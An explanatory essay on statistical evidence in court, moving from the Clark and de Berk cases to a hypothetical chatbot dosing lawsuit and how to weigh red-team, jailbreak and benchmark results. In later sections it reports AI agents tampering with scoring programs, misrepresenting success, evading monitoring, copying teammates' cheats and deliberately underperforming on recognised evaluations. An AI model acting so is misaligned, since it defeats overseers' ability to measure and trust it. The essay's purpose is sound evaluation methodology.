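The more serious error was to look at only one explanation. Dawid shows this by applying the same reasoning to a different conclusion. The chance that two babies in a family will both die, from any cause, is tiny, so anyone who rejects a story because it is improbable should conclude that Christopher and Harry are still alive. The jury already knew that something very rare had happened. They had to decide which rare thing it was, and nobody at the trial asked how often a parent murders two babies. (Prosecutors have made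 the same omission with clusters of deaths in hospitals.)

To illustrate the missing comparison, Dawid applied Meadow's multiplication to official homicide figures and got a probability of about 1 in 2 billion for two murders. He considers this at least as spurious as Meadow's figure. But if we take both figures at face value, two cot deaths are about 27 times as likely as two murders, and the probability of guilt before any medical evidence is about 3.5%. Some newspapers committed the prosecutor's fallacy by reporting 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental.

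The comparison must also use the same kind of family for both explanations. In *Beyond reasonable doubt*, the mathematics writer Helen Joyce (2002) objected that the prosecution counted the features that made cot death rarer in a household like the Clarks' but left out that the same features also make murder rarer.

The list of explanations must be complete too. "Two cot deaths or two murders" leaves out death from an identifiable illness, which was the original finding for Christopher and which new evidence suggested for Harry. It also leaves out one natural death and one murder. Kay pointed out that the jury had to return a separate verdict for each boy, and that once they decided either death was not a cot death, the 1 in 73 million figure became irrelevant.

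### Hill's comparison

Ray Hill, a mathematician at Salford University who worked to free Clark, made the comparison with better data. He started with single deaths. England and Wales had about 30 infant homicides among 650,000 births a year, or 1 in 21,700. About 1 baby in 1,300 died of cot death. A baby was therefore about 17 times as likely to die of cot death as to be a victim of homicide, according to the science magazine Cosmos.

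For two deaths, he needed to know how much a first death changes the chance of a second under each explanation. In his early work, which Joyce reports, he estimated that siblings of a cot death victim were 10 to 22 times as likely as other babies to die the same way. By 2004 he had lowered this to between 5 and 10 times, according to the Folbigg Inquiry. For murder, Sesardic reports that Hill put the chance of a second killing after a first at 0.0078, or 1 in 128. With the lower estimate of five times, his inputs give

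- two cot deaths: 1/1,303 × 5/1,303, or about 1 in 340,000
- two murders: 1/21,700 × 1/128, or about 1 in 2.8 million

Two cot deaths are then about 8 times as likely as two murders. With the higher estimate of ten times, the odds are 16 to 1. Joyce made a rougher calculation, using 1 in 100,000 for two cot deaths and a tenth of the single murder rate for two murders. Her odds were just over 2 to 1 in favour of natural deaths, a probability of just over two-thirds. She presented this only as a check on whether the deaths alone were compelling evidence of guilt.

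Sesardic disputed the figures Hill used. He argued that some recorded cot deaths must be undetected murders, because doctors diagnose cot death when they find no other cause. For single deaths, recorded cot deaths outnumber recorded murders by about 16 to 1, so if 10% of those cot deaths were murders, the number of murders would more than double and the ratio would fall to under 6 to 1. He also thought Hill's estimate of the chance of a second murder was far too low, because a mother whose first murder goes undetected still has the care of her next baby. Sesardic preferred 1 in 10, which he took from Joyce's rough calculation.

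The odds change as follows. The top row has Hill's inputs, the bottom row has Sesardic's main example, and the two between combine them:

| Cot deaths that are hidden murders | Risk of a second cot death | Chance of a second murder | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times the usual | 1 in 128 | 8 to 1 for cot deaths |
| 10% | 4 times the usual | 1 in 128 | 2 to 1 for cot deaths |
| 10% | 4 times the usual | 1 in 10 | 6 to 1 for murders |
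| 10% | The usual | 1 in 10 | 25 to 1 for murders |

The chance of a second murder matters most to the comparison, but it has the least data behind it. Sesardic concedes that nobody can observe how often undetected killers kill again. This input is too uncertain for the comparison to show that Clark was probably innocent, or for Sesardic's version to show that she was probably guilty. The comparison does show how little the rarity of cot deaths proves. Even at odds of 25 to 1 for murder, the probability of murder is 96%, whereas the jury had heard a figure that seemed to leave a 1 in 73 million chance of innocence.

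All these odds must still be multiplied by the likelihood ratio for the medical evidence. Sesardic fairly objects that Joyce treated the deaths themselves as the only evidence, although the trial was mostly about injuries such as bleeding around Harry's spine. If those injuries were more probable after an assault than after a natural death, they raised the odds of murder. The bacteria in Harry's spinal fluid lowered the odds, but the jury never got to consider that evidence.

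### An overdose with no transcript

The medication case raises the same problem if the company has lost the transcript. The audit suggests that about 600 of the year's 2 million dosing conversations contain a dangerous answer. Suppose that 1 in 50 of those is followed by an overdose, and that 1 in 100,000 of the other conversations is too, because people misread labels, forget that they have already taken a dose or take too much on purpose. Then a typical year looks like this:

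| | Overdose | No overdose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| No dangerous answer | 20 | 1,999,380 | 1,999,400 |
| Total | 32 | 1,999,968 | 2,000,000 |

The claimant is one of the 32 people in the overdose column, 12 of whom had received a dangerous answer. Without other evidence, the probability that the claimant's overdose followed a dangerous answer is 12 in 32, or 37.5%.

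If the company cites its failure rate of 0.03%, it is giving only the base rate. The claimant's conversation ended in an overdose, which is 2,000 times as likely after a dangerous answer as after any other. The probability that the claimant received a dangerous answer is therefore about 37.5%, or 1,250 times the company's figure.

Overdoses follow only 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations, but there are so many harmless conversations that 20 of the 32 overdoses follow one. If the claimant argues from the 1 in 100,000 figure that a dangerous answer is 99.999% certain, that is the prosecutor's fallacy again.

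Both sides have quoted a correct rate, but neither has compared the two ways a user of the assistant could come to overdose. A claimant with a 37.5% probability and no other evidence would lose in a civil court.

### How far the answer moves

The 37.5% is only as good as the rates behind it. Changing one at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Overdoses after dangerous answers | Other overdoses | Probability |
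|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 | 37.5% |
| 1 in 20 dangerous answers precedes an overdose | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 1 in 100 dangerous answers does | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| 1 in 200,000 other conversations does | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 1 in 50,000 other conversations does | 12 | 40 | 23% |

The probability is above 50% if more than 1 in 30 dangerous answers is followed by an overdose. If each of the two overdose rates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the probability could be anywhere from 13% to 71%.

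The failure rate is also uncertain, because the pharmacists found only 12 dangerous answers. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 12, which allows for chance in sampling, runs from about 6 to 21. Across that range, the probability varies from 24% to 51% if the other inputs stay fixed.

The choice of comparison group can matter even more. Suppose the claimant is one of the patients described earlier whose unusual combination of drugs raises the risk to 3% per conversation. With the same overdose rates, the probability rises to 98%. But Joyce's objection would then apply to the claimant's expert unless both overdose rates were also for such patients. If such patients, even without bad advice, overdose ten times as often as other people, the probability is 86%.

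Evidence about the particular conversation can also outweigh the averages. Suppose the transcript is gone, but the monitoring log shows a flag on this user's conversation. With the error rates used earlier, the monitor flags 80% of dangerous answers and 10% of harmless ones, so it would flag about 9.6 of the 12 conversations with a dangerous answer and 2 of the other 20. The flag therefore raises the probability that this user received a dangerous answer to 83%. If the log shows no flag, the probability falls to 12%. These figures assume that the monitor is equally accurate for conversations that end in an overdose, which someone would have to check.

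### Who should supply the inputs

A witness who asserted without evidence that 1 in 50 dangerous answers precedes an overdose would repeat the prosecutor's mistake in *Collins*. Whoever relies on a rate should have to produce the evidence for it, and a well-known expert's opinion is not a substitute. An editor's note to Hill's *Multiple sudden infant deaths* traces "Meadow's Law", a rule of thumb widely quoted in infant death cases, to a textbook by two American pathologists, who gave no data for their claim that a third cot death in a family is homicide.

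The company has the audit and the count of conversations, and hospitals and poison centres may know how often similar patients overdose without using the assistant. The 1 in 50 is the hardest input to obtain, because someone has to find out what happened to people who received dangerous answers. The audit found only 12 such answers, and if 1 in 50 leads to an overdose, most likely none of the 12 did. To observe even ten overdoses, the company would need to follow up about 500 dangerous answers, which means searching some 1.7 million conversations. If nobody has done this, the expert should give a range and explain where it comes from.

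The claimant cannot do that work without the company's records, including any that the company's experts consider unimportant. Williams believed he could discount Harry's test results, so he did not pass them on. Kay rejected this practice outright because the other doctors depended on Williams for the material they needed to form their own opinions.

Experts should also supply rates for both explanations. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered what should have happened at Clark's trial. According to the Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy, it would have expected an expert who gave a reliable figure for two cot deaths to try to formulate a "counterbalancing probability" for the other side's case. The government did not adopt the Commission's reforms as proposed, but a cross-examiner can still ask for the second figure.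 An expert who says that overdoses follow only 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations should have to say how often they follow dangerous ones, and how common dangerous ones are.

Some experts choose the starting odds themselves without making it obvious. *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments* describes DNA analysts in paternity cases who assume even odds that the accused man is the father, multiply by the likelihood ratio, and report a probability such as 0.999999. An expert who did this in the medication case would start by assuming that a dangerous answer was as likely as a safe one, and the ratio of 2,000 would become a probability of 99.95%. With the audit's starting odds of about 1 to 3,300, the same ratio gives 37.5%.

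## What benchmark and red-team results can prove

In the medication case, the company's lawyer will want jurors to hear that the assistant gave no dangerous answers to 500 test prompts. The claimant's lawyer will want them to hear that red-teamers got dangerous answers in 120 of 200 conversations. Both figures are accurate, but jurors could easily read too much into either.

### No failures in 500 prompts

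A system that fails rarely will often pass a short test by luck. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to each prompt with probability p, and the prompts are independent, the chance that all 500 answers are safe is (1 − p)^500. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

This is the 95% upper confidence bound. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 article "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" An expert who wants to match the usual two-sided interval will use 2.5% instead of 5% and get 0.74%, so two honest experts can quote different bounds for the same test.

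Across 2 million dosing conversations a year, a rate of 0.6% would mean 12,000 dangerous answers. The clean result is therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to 12,000 a year. The audit found failures, but it is much more informative because its estimate of about 600 a year has a 95% interval of roughly 310 to 1,050.

Both lawyers could misuse the bound. The company's lawyer might say the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.6%. But the 5% is the chance of a clean result if the rate is 0.6%, and treating it as the chance that the rate is 0.6% or higher repeats the prosecutor's fallacy. The claimant's lawyer might say the test indicates 12,000 dangerous answers a year, when it only fails to rule out that many.

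### How far a clean result should move an opinion

Suppose the company argues that the audit was unlucky and that the true rate is a tenth of what the pharmacists found, or 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 98.5% of 500-prompt tests would show no failures, compared with 86.1% at the audited rate of 3 in 10,000. A test with no failures therefore does little to distinguish the two rates. The likelihood ratio is 0.861 ÷ 0.985, or about 0.87, so a juror who thought the rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 47%.

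A clean result on the same 500 prompts is strong evidence against a much higher failure rate. If the failure rate on such prompts were 1%, only 0.7% of 500-prompt tests would come out clean, so the result favours the audited rate over a 1% rate by about 130 to 1.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a general rule for this. Let p be the worrying failure rate and r × p the acceptable one, where r is a fraction such as one half. If n prompts produce no failures, the likelihood ratio is

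LR = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

When p is small, this is close to e^(−np(1 − r)). Now suppose that someone wants the clean result to reduce the odds of the worrying rate to a fraction t of what they were. Setting the ratio equal to t and solving for n gives the number of prompts needed:

n ≈ −ln(t) / [p(1 − r)]

Solving for p instead gives the lowest worrying rate that a test of N prompts can deal with:

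minimum p ≈ −ln(t) / [N(1 − r)]

Kaur defines a result's evidential ceiling as the most it can move the odds on a given testing budget. If the worrying failure rate is above the minimum, a test within that budget that finds no failures can provide evidence as strong as required. If the rate is below the minimum, the evidence will be too weak, however varied the prompts are.

If the acceptable failure rate is one tenth of the worrying one, 500 clean prompts can reduce the odds of the worrying rate tenfold only if that rate is at least about 0.5%, which is 17 times the audited rate. To get the same reduction at the audited rate, the company would need about 8,500 clean prompts, and if the audit is right, it would have only an 8% chance of getting through that many without a failure.

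Kaur's own figures use an acceptable rate of half the worrying one, which is harder to tell apart:

| Worrying rate | Clean prompts needed to halve its odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The algebra is correct, and Kaur acknowledges that it is elementary. It assumes that the prompts are approximately independent, that the scoring rule stays fixed, and that the court is choosing between two particular rates. An expert has a lot of freedom in choosing those rates. The company's expert could compare the audited rate with 1% and report odds of 130 to 1. The claimant's expert could compare it with 3 in 100,000 and report that the test proved almost nothing. A cross-examiner should ask which two rates the expert compared, and why.

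Kaur finds that, in a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the worrying rate is above about 1 in 750. At a worrying rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of half that, both results favour the acceptable rate. A system with the 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with the acceptable rate between two and three times, so a single failure favours the better system by about 7 to 1, and no failures by 14 to 1. A lawyer might misread Kaur's finding as showing that a clean test can cancel out a known failure.

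A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the system is capable of producing this output. Kaur points out that when failures are rare, a clean result is almost no evidence that the system is incapable of it, because a capable system would probably pass too.

### What a 60% attack success rate adds

The 60% in the medication case might help jurors distinguish an unsafe assistant from a safe one, even though it does not estimate the risk to ordinary patients. To use it this way, they need to know how often the same red team would succeed against a safe assistant.

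Kaur extends the formula by replacing the two failure rates with the attackers' success rates against an unsafe system and a safe one. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, so the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark used to decide whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of safe systems instead of 10%, its failure reduces the odds by only a third, and five such failed campaigns together reduce them less than the single one in the first example.

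By the same reasoning, a successful attack multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 9 in the first case (0.9 ÷ 0.1) and by about 1.06 in the second (0.9 ÷ 0.85). A report that gives only the attack success rate omits the number that differs between these cases, which is the probability that the attack would succeed against a safe system.

In the medication case, suppose the red team would get dangerous answers in 60% of conversations with an unsafe assistant and in 55% with an assistant that pharmacists regard as safe. Getting dangerous answers in 120 of 200 conversations would then multiply the odds that this assistant is unsafe by only 2.8, even if the conversations are independent. If a safe assistant would give dangerous answers in 10% of conversations, the same result would be overwhelming evidence that this one is unsafe.

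The 200 conversations are probably not independent, because red-teamers reuse whatever works. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone, preferably a different person, has to start again from the beginning. If four red-teamers held the 200 conversations, the company has closer to four trials than 200.

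Attackers can break almost every AI system. In a contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and they broke every model at least once, according to the company's *Latest News*. Proof that attackers once broke a system therefore does little to distinguish it from its rivals. The rate at which attacks succeed is more useful. In a November 2026 contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least.

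To measure how often attackers succeed against an unsafe system, testers need a positive control, which is a system they already know is unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often their tests detect them. The success rate against a safe system is harder to measure because people first have to agree that some system is safe.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

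A claimant may also argue that a rival's product had a lower attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such a comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. The paper illustrates the first condition with a drug trial in which more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, which does not show that the new treatment is better.

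A well-known study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, reported that its new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older method on 31%. But the researchers generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and kept the one most likely to count as a success, while the older method got a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

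Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone works. They took 160 requests from another study, in which a Llama 2 model had complied with 31% on the first try. They sent each request 50 times, unaltered, with the model set to vary its answers widely, and it complied at least once with 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88%. The two studies used different graders, so the gap means little, but most of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from the number of tries.

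The unit counted can change the rate just as much. One tally on Gray Swan's tracker shows 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Of the 4,508 people who made those attempts, 1,179, or 26%, succeeded at least once. News reports can leave the unit unclear. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attackers beat one Nvidia model "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", but no whole number of successes out of 15 gives 94.3%. The figure is probably the share of attacks that worked at least once in 15 tries. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 17% per try would produce it.

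Developers' reports often omit the counts needed to resolve this. Among nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which testers generated five responses to each of 328 prompts and judged at least one response harmful for 4 of the prompts. The report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

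The requests may also not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the 160 requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were about political activities, and supposedly all violated OpenAI's policy. The researchers judged that compliance would clearly violate the policy in one case, clearly not in two, and arguably in the other seven. A high attack success rate on such requests is weak evidence of danger. The claimant's lawyer should read the red-teamers' 200 conversations before relying on the 60% figure, and the company's lawyer should read the 500 prompts.

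### Mistakes by the grader

Pharmacists checked the answers in the audit. Suppose that the company had saved money by using an automated grader that catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On the same 40,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Harmless | 400 | 39,588 | 39,988 |
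| Total | 411 | 39,589 | 40,000 |

The grader would report a failure rate of about 1%, 34 times the true rate. Only 11 of its 411 flags would be correct because, as with the monitor, harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If a is the true failure rate, then on average

reported rate = (share of failures caught × a) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − a))

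On the red-team test, the same grader would make a much smaller error in the other direction. If 60% of the answers are truly dangerous, it would label 0.9 × 60% + 0.01 × 40%, or 54.4%, as dangerous. So an expert who testifies that the grader is "about 99% accurate" has not told the court how wrong a particular rate may be.

An expert can solve the formula for *a* to correct the reported rate, but the correction is unreliable when failures are rare. If the grader flags 0.95% of harmless answers and the expert assumes 1%, the expert will subtract about 20 too many false flags, which is more than the total number of real failures in the audit. It is safer to have pharmacists review the 411 flagged conversations, along with a random sample of the others to find failures the grader missed.

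Grader errors also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. Its mistakes are mostly missed failures on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the choice of grader matters. They attacked two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with 520 harmful requests each and gave the same outputs to eight automated graders. One of the researchers also labelled them by hand, and counted 4.2% of the attacks on Llama-2 and 5.0% of those on Llama-3 as successful. The graders' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two graders even disagreed about which model was safer:

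| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the researcher had not counted, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool probably flagged them because the refusals mentioned a bomb.

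The cutoff for success can matter as much as the choice of grader. One grader scored each response from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The human labels are an imperfect standard because they come from one person, who could not check every factual claim, but the disagreement among the eight graders does not depend on those labels.

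Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. Wan and colleagues distinguish between complying with a request and producing something that could hurt somebody. Of 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. In the medication case, the assistant might state a dangerous dose and then tell the patient to ask a pharmacist first, or it might state a dose too low to work. The 12 and the 120 could change depending on whether such answers count as "dangerous", so a lawyer should ask for the written definition that the pharmacists and red-teamers used.

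UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated grader to detect cheating by AI models, and checked it against cases that people had identified. Because the grader may miss some cases, the institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable only if false alarms are few. In the example above, the grader misses one real failure but adds 400 false ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of these judgements by planting shortcuts in the test tasks, so that software can detect when a model takes one.

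### Why 500 runs may not be 500 trials

Gray Swan's tracker also reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and says the testers ran each variant of a scenario five times.

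Repeating a scenario shows how consistently an agent behaves in it, but much less about how the agent would behave in a new one. Suppose an agent is tested 20 times in each of 25 scenarios, and it always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. It cheats in 20 of 500 runs, or 4%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2.5% to 6.1%. But the testers have seen only 25 scenarios, one of which led to cheating, and the 95% interval for 1 in 25 is 0.1% to 20%.

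Most cases fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that a clustered sample is worth as

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 500 runs in groups of 20, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 172 independent runs. If the runs in each scenario always agree, it leaves 25.

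A chess experiment shows how much a result can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested the chess ability of OpenAI's Astra model in an environment that contained a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts. Hoang then added a short definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. Running the first prompt 20 more times would have given a more precise rate, but it would not have shown that a few sentences could change that rate. Hoang also doubts that using the engine was cheating under the original wording, since a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability.

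Agents that can see each other's work are even less independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with over 20,000 agents, in which 94% of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. One early cheat can therefore lead to dozens of recorded failures.

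Gray Swan's rates are still useful. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which makes it very hard to explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% by chance. Chance could much more easily explain the gap between 4.1% and 8.0%. Since all the models faced the same 25 scenarios, it is better to compare two models by taking the difference between them in each scenario and measuring how much it varies. An expert who relies on such an interval should be able to say whether it allows for the choice of scenarios or only for variation between runs.

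The company's clean result could have the same weakness. Suppose its testers wrote 25 question templates and filled each with 20 drug names. If the assistant handles all the questions from a given template the same way, the 500 prompts count as only 25 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to 11%.

### From the test to the patient's conversation

All these bounds apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur emphasises that a clean result places no upper limit on failures in use unless someone shows that the test resembles use. Suppose the company's 500 prompts each asked about a single common drug, but the dangerous answers all go to patients taking an unusual combination. The company would learn nothing about those patients even if it ran 5 million such prompts.

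Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. By one measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

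Results also depend on how hard the tasks are. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Researchers who study real use don't have to guess which tasks people will bring. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting success in about 2% of them and evading monitoring in about another 2%. But the sessions came from one public collection and the research group's own work, so they may not represent other users.

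The company also tested only single questions, so its results cannot show whether the risk rises during a long conversation. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure. If a claimant has a long transcript, the company would need to test conversations of similar length and count each whole conversation as one statistical trial.

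The system may have changed between the test and the injury. A company can replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions or give it new tools, all under the same product name. These changes can raise or lower the failure rate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment cut the cheating rate by 88% without reducing success on the tasks. The lawyers therefore need to know which model, instructions and settings produced the answer the claimant received, and whether any test used the same ones.

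A small test can easily miss a real difference between the old and new versions, so a company that reports no significant difference may have shown little. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. None of the eight public test collections in the paper is that large. The most widely cited has 520 prompts, which gives a 23% chance of detecting the same drop.

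Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise. Suppose the assistant recognised 400 of the 500 prompts as tests and was especially careful with those. Only the other 100 would then be evidence about normal use, and the upper bound would rise from 0.6% to 3%. If it recognised all 500, a clean result would be equally likely whatever its failure rate with patients, and more prompts of the same kind would not help. A model can also pass by exploiting a loophole in the test. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this problem in its work on cheating in evaluations.

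A positive control does not fully solve this, because the testers' control may not hide its behaviour the way the real system does. An audit of live conversations is less vulnerable, since the patients and their questions are real and the pharmacists read the answers only afterwards.

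## Judging incident counts and failure rates against a fair baseline

The pharmacists' audit shows how often the medication assistant gives dangerous answers, but not whether patients who use it are harmed more than they would be without it. To judge that, a court needs a baseline, the number of injuries to expect without the suspected cause. Criminal courts have faced the same problem when a nurse was on duty for an unusual number of deaths.

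### Lucia de Berk and 1 in 342 million

Lucia de Berk was a Dutch children's nurse. Her colleagues had gossiped for months about her personality and difficult childhood, and when a child in her care died suddenly, the hospital treated the death as suspicious. Hospital officials then picked out eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts, according to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society by Green, Gill and colleagues (2022). Investigators linked her to other incidents at two hospitals where she had worked before. In 2003 a court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders, and in 2004 an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven.

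The court had consulted Henk Elffers, a law psychologist with a degree in mathematics. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, reproduce his data. An incident is a death or a medical emergency:

| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
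| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

De Berk worked 12% of the shifts and was on duty for 52% of the incidents. Elffers assumed that an incident was equally likely in every shift, whoever was working, and that incidents were independent. He then calculated a p-value for each ward, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were involved.

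At the children's hospital, the probability that all eight incidents would fall in her shifts was about 1 in 9 million. Elffers multiplied this by 27, because any of the 27 nurses on the ward might have come under suspicion, and got about 1 in 335,000. The p-values for the other wards were about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14. He did not adjust those, since de Berk was already a suspect by then. Finally, he multiplied all three:

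1/335,000 × 1/73 × 1/14 ≈ 1/342,000,000

Multiplying the p-values in the last step was a mistake, because the product of several p-values is not itself a p-value. Suppose a nurse works on ten wards and has an ordinary p-value of one half on each. Multiplying them gives 1 in 1,024, and she would look guiltier with each ward added. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gives about 1 in 1.6 million for Elffers's three. Gill and colleagues pooled the wards instead and got 1 in 3.8 million.

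Those figures would still alarm most judges. The assumption that all nurses and shifts are alike did more damage than the multiplication. A nurse decides when to call a doctor, and an incident enters the records only if she does. Some nurses take sicker patients or work more of the shifts in which patients tend to deteriorate. Gill and colleagues therefore let the rate of incidents vary from nurse to nurse, following an exponential distribution. If m is the number of incidents that an average nurse would see in the same number of shifts, the probability of seeing k or more becomes

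P(k or more) = [m / (1 + m)]^k

For de Berk's 201 shifts, m is 3.13, and the probability of 14 or more incidents is (3.13/4.13)^14, or about 1 in 49.

Gill and colleagues call this a modest amount of variation, which is debatable. Under their model, two nurses picked at random have an 18% chance of differing at least tenfold in their incident rates. They had no data on how much nurses really differ and acknowledge that other distributions are possible, so the 1 in 49 is best taken as showing that the answer depends on this unmeasured variation. Green and colleagues suggest that the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25, but Richard Gill is an author of both works, so the two figures are not independent estimates.

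### How the investigators counted

The counts were unreliable. Nobody had formally defined an incident, and the investigators relied partly on the memories of witnesses who knew de Berk was the suspect. The investigators discarded incidents outside her shifts and relabelled others without a clear reason. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) points out that several medical experts classified incidents as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, explicitly because de Berk was there. Counting such incidents as evidence against her was circular.

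Even small omissions matter in such a calculation. The table shows no incidents in the 887 shifts at the children's hospital that de Berk did not work. Gill and colleagues worked out what would happen to the 1 in 9 million if the investigators had missed a few:

| Missed incidents in other nurses' shifts | Probability that chance alone gives de Berk at least eight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 million |
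| 1 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 4 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,900 |

The baseline period was misleading too. Elffers believed that the children's ward had far more incidents than expected, since it had none the year before. But two years before, it had even more than in the year under investigation. The hospital director had not told the investigators about those earlier incidents, because the ward had a different name at the time.

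The appeal court said its verdict did not rest on statistical calculations. According to Gill and colleagues, however, the court needed other evidence to prove only one or two murders, and then accepted the rest partly because so many incidents during one nurse's shifts seemed very improbable. Because the court gave no figure for that improbability, the argument was harder for statisticians to attack.

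De Berk left prison in 2008, and a court acquitted her in 2010. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* attributes this mainly to the collapse of the toxicology evidence about the death that started the investigation. As in Sally Clark's second appeal, medical evidence did more than statistics to overturn the convictions.

### Advice on suspected medical murder

The Royal Statistical Society commissioned the 2022 report because it was worried about such cases. Green and colleagues point out that a coincidence can be very unlikely for any particular person and almost certain to happen to someone. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance that a particular day gets eight or more is under 1%, but the chance that at least one day does is over 93%. There are millions of nurses and doctors, so a few will have alarming clusters of deaths by chance. If a hospital noticed a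 nurse only because of such a cluster, the cluster is much weaker evidence against her than its p-value makes it seem.

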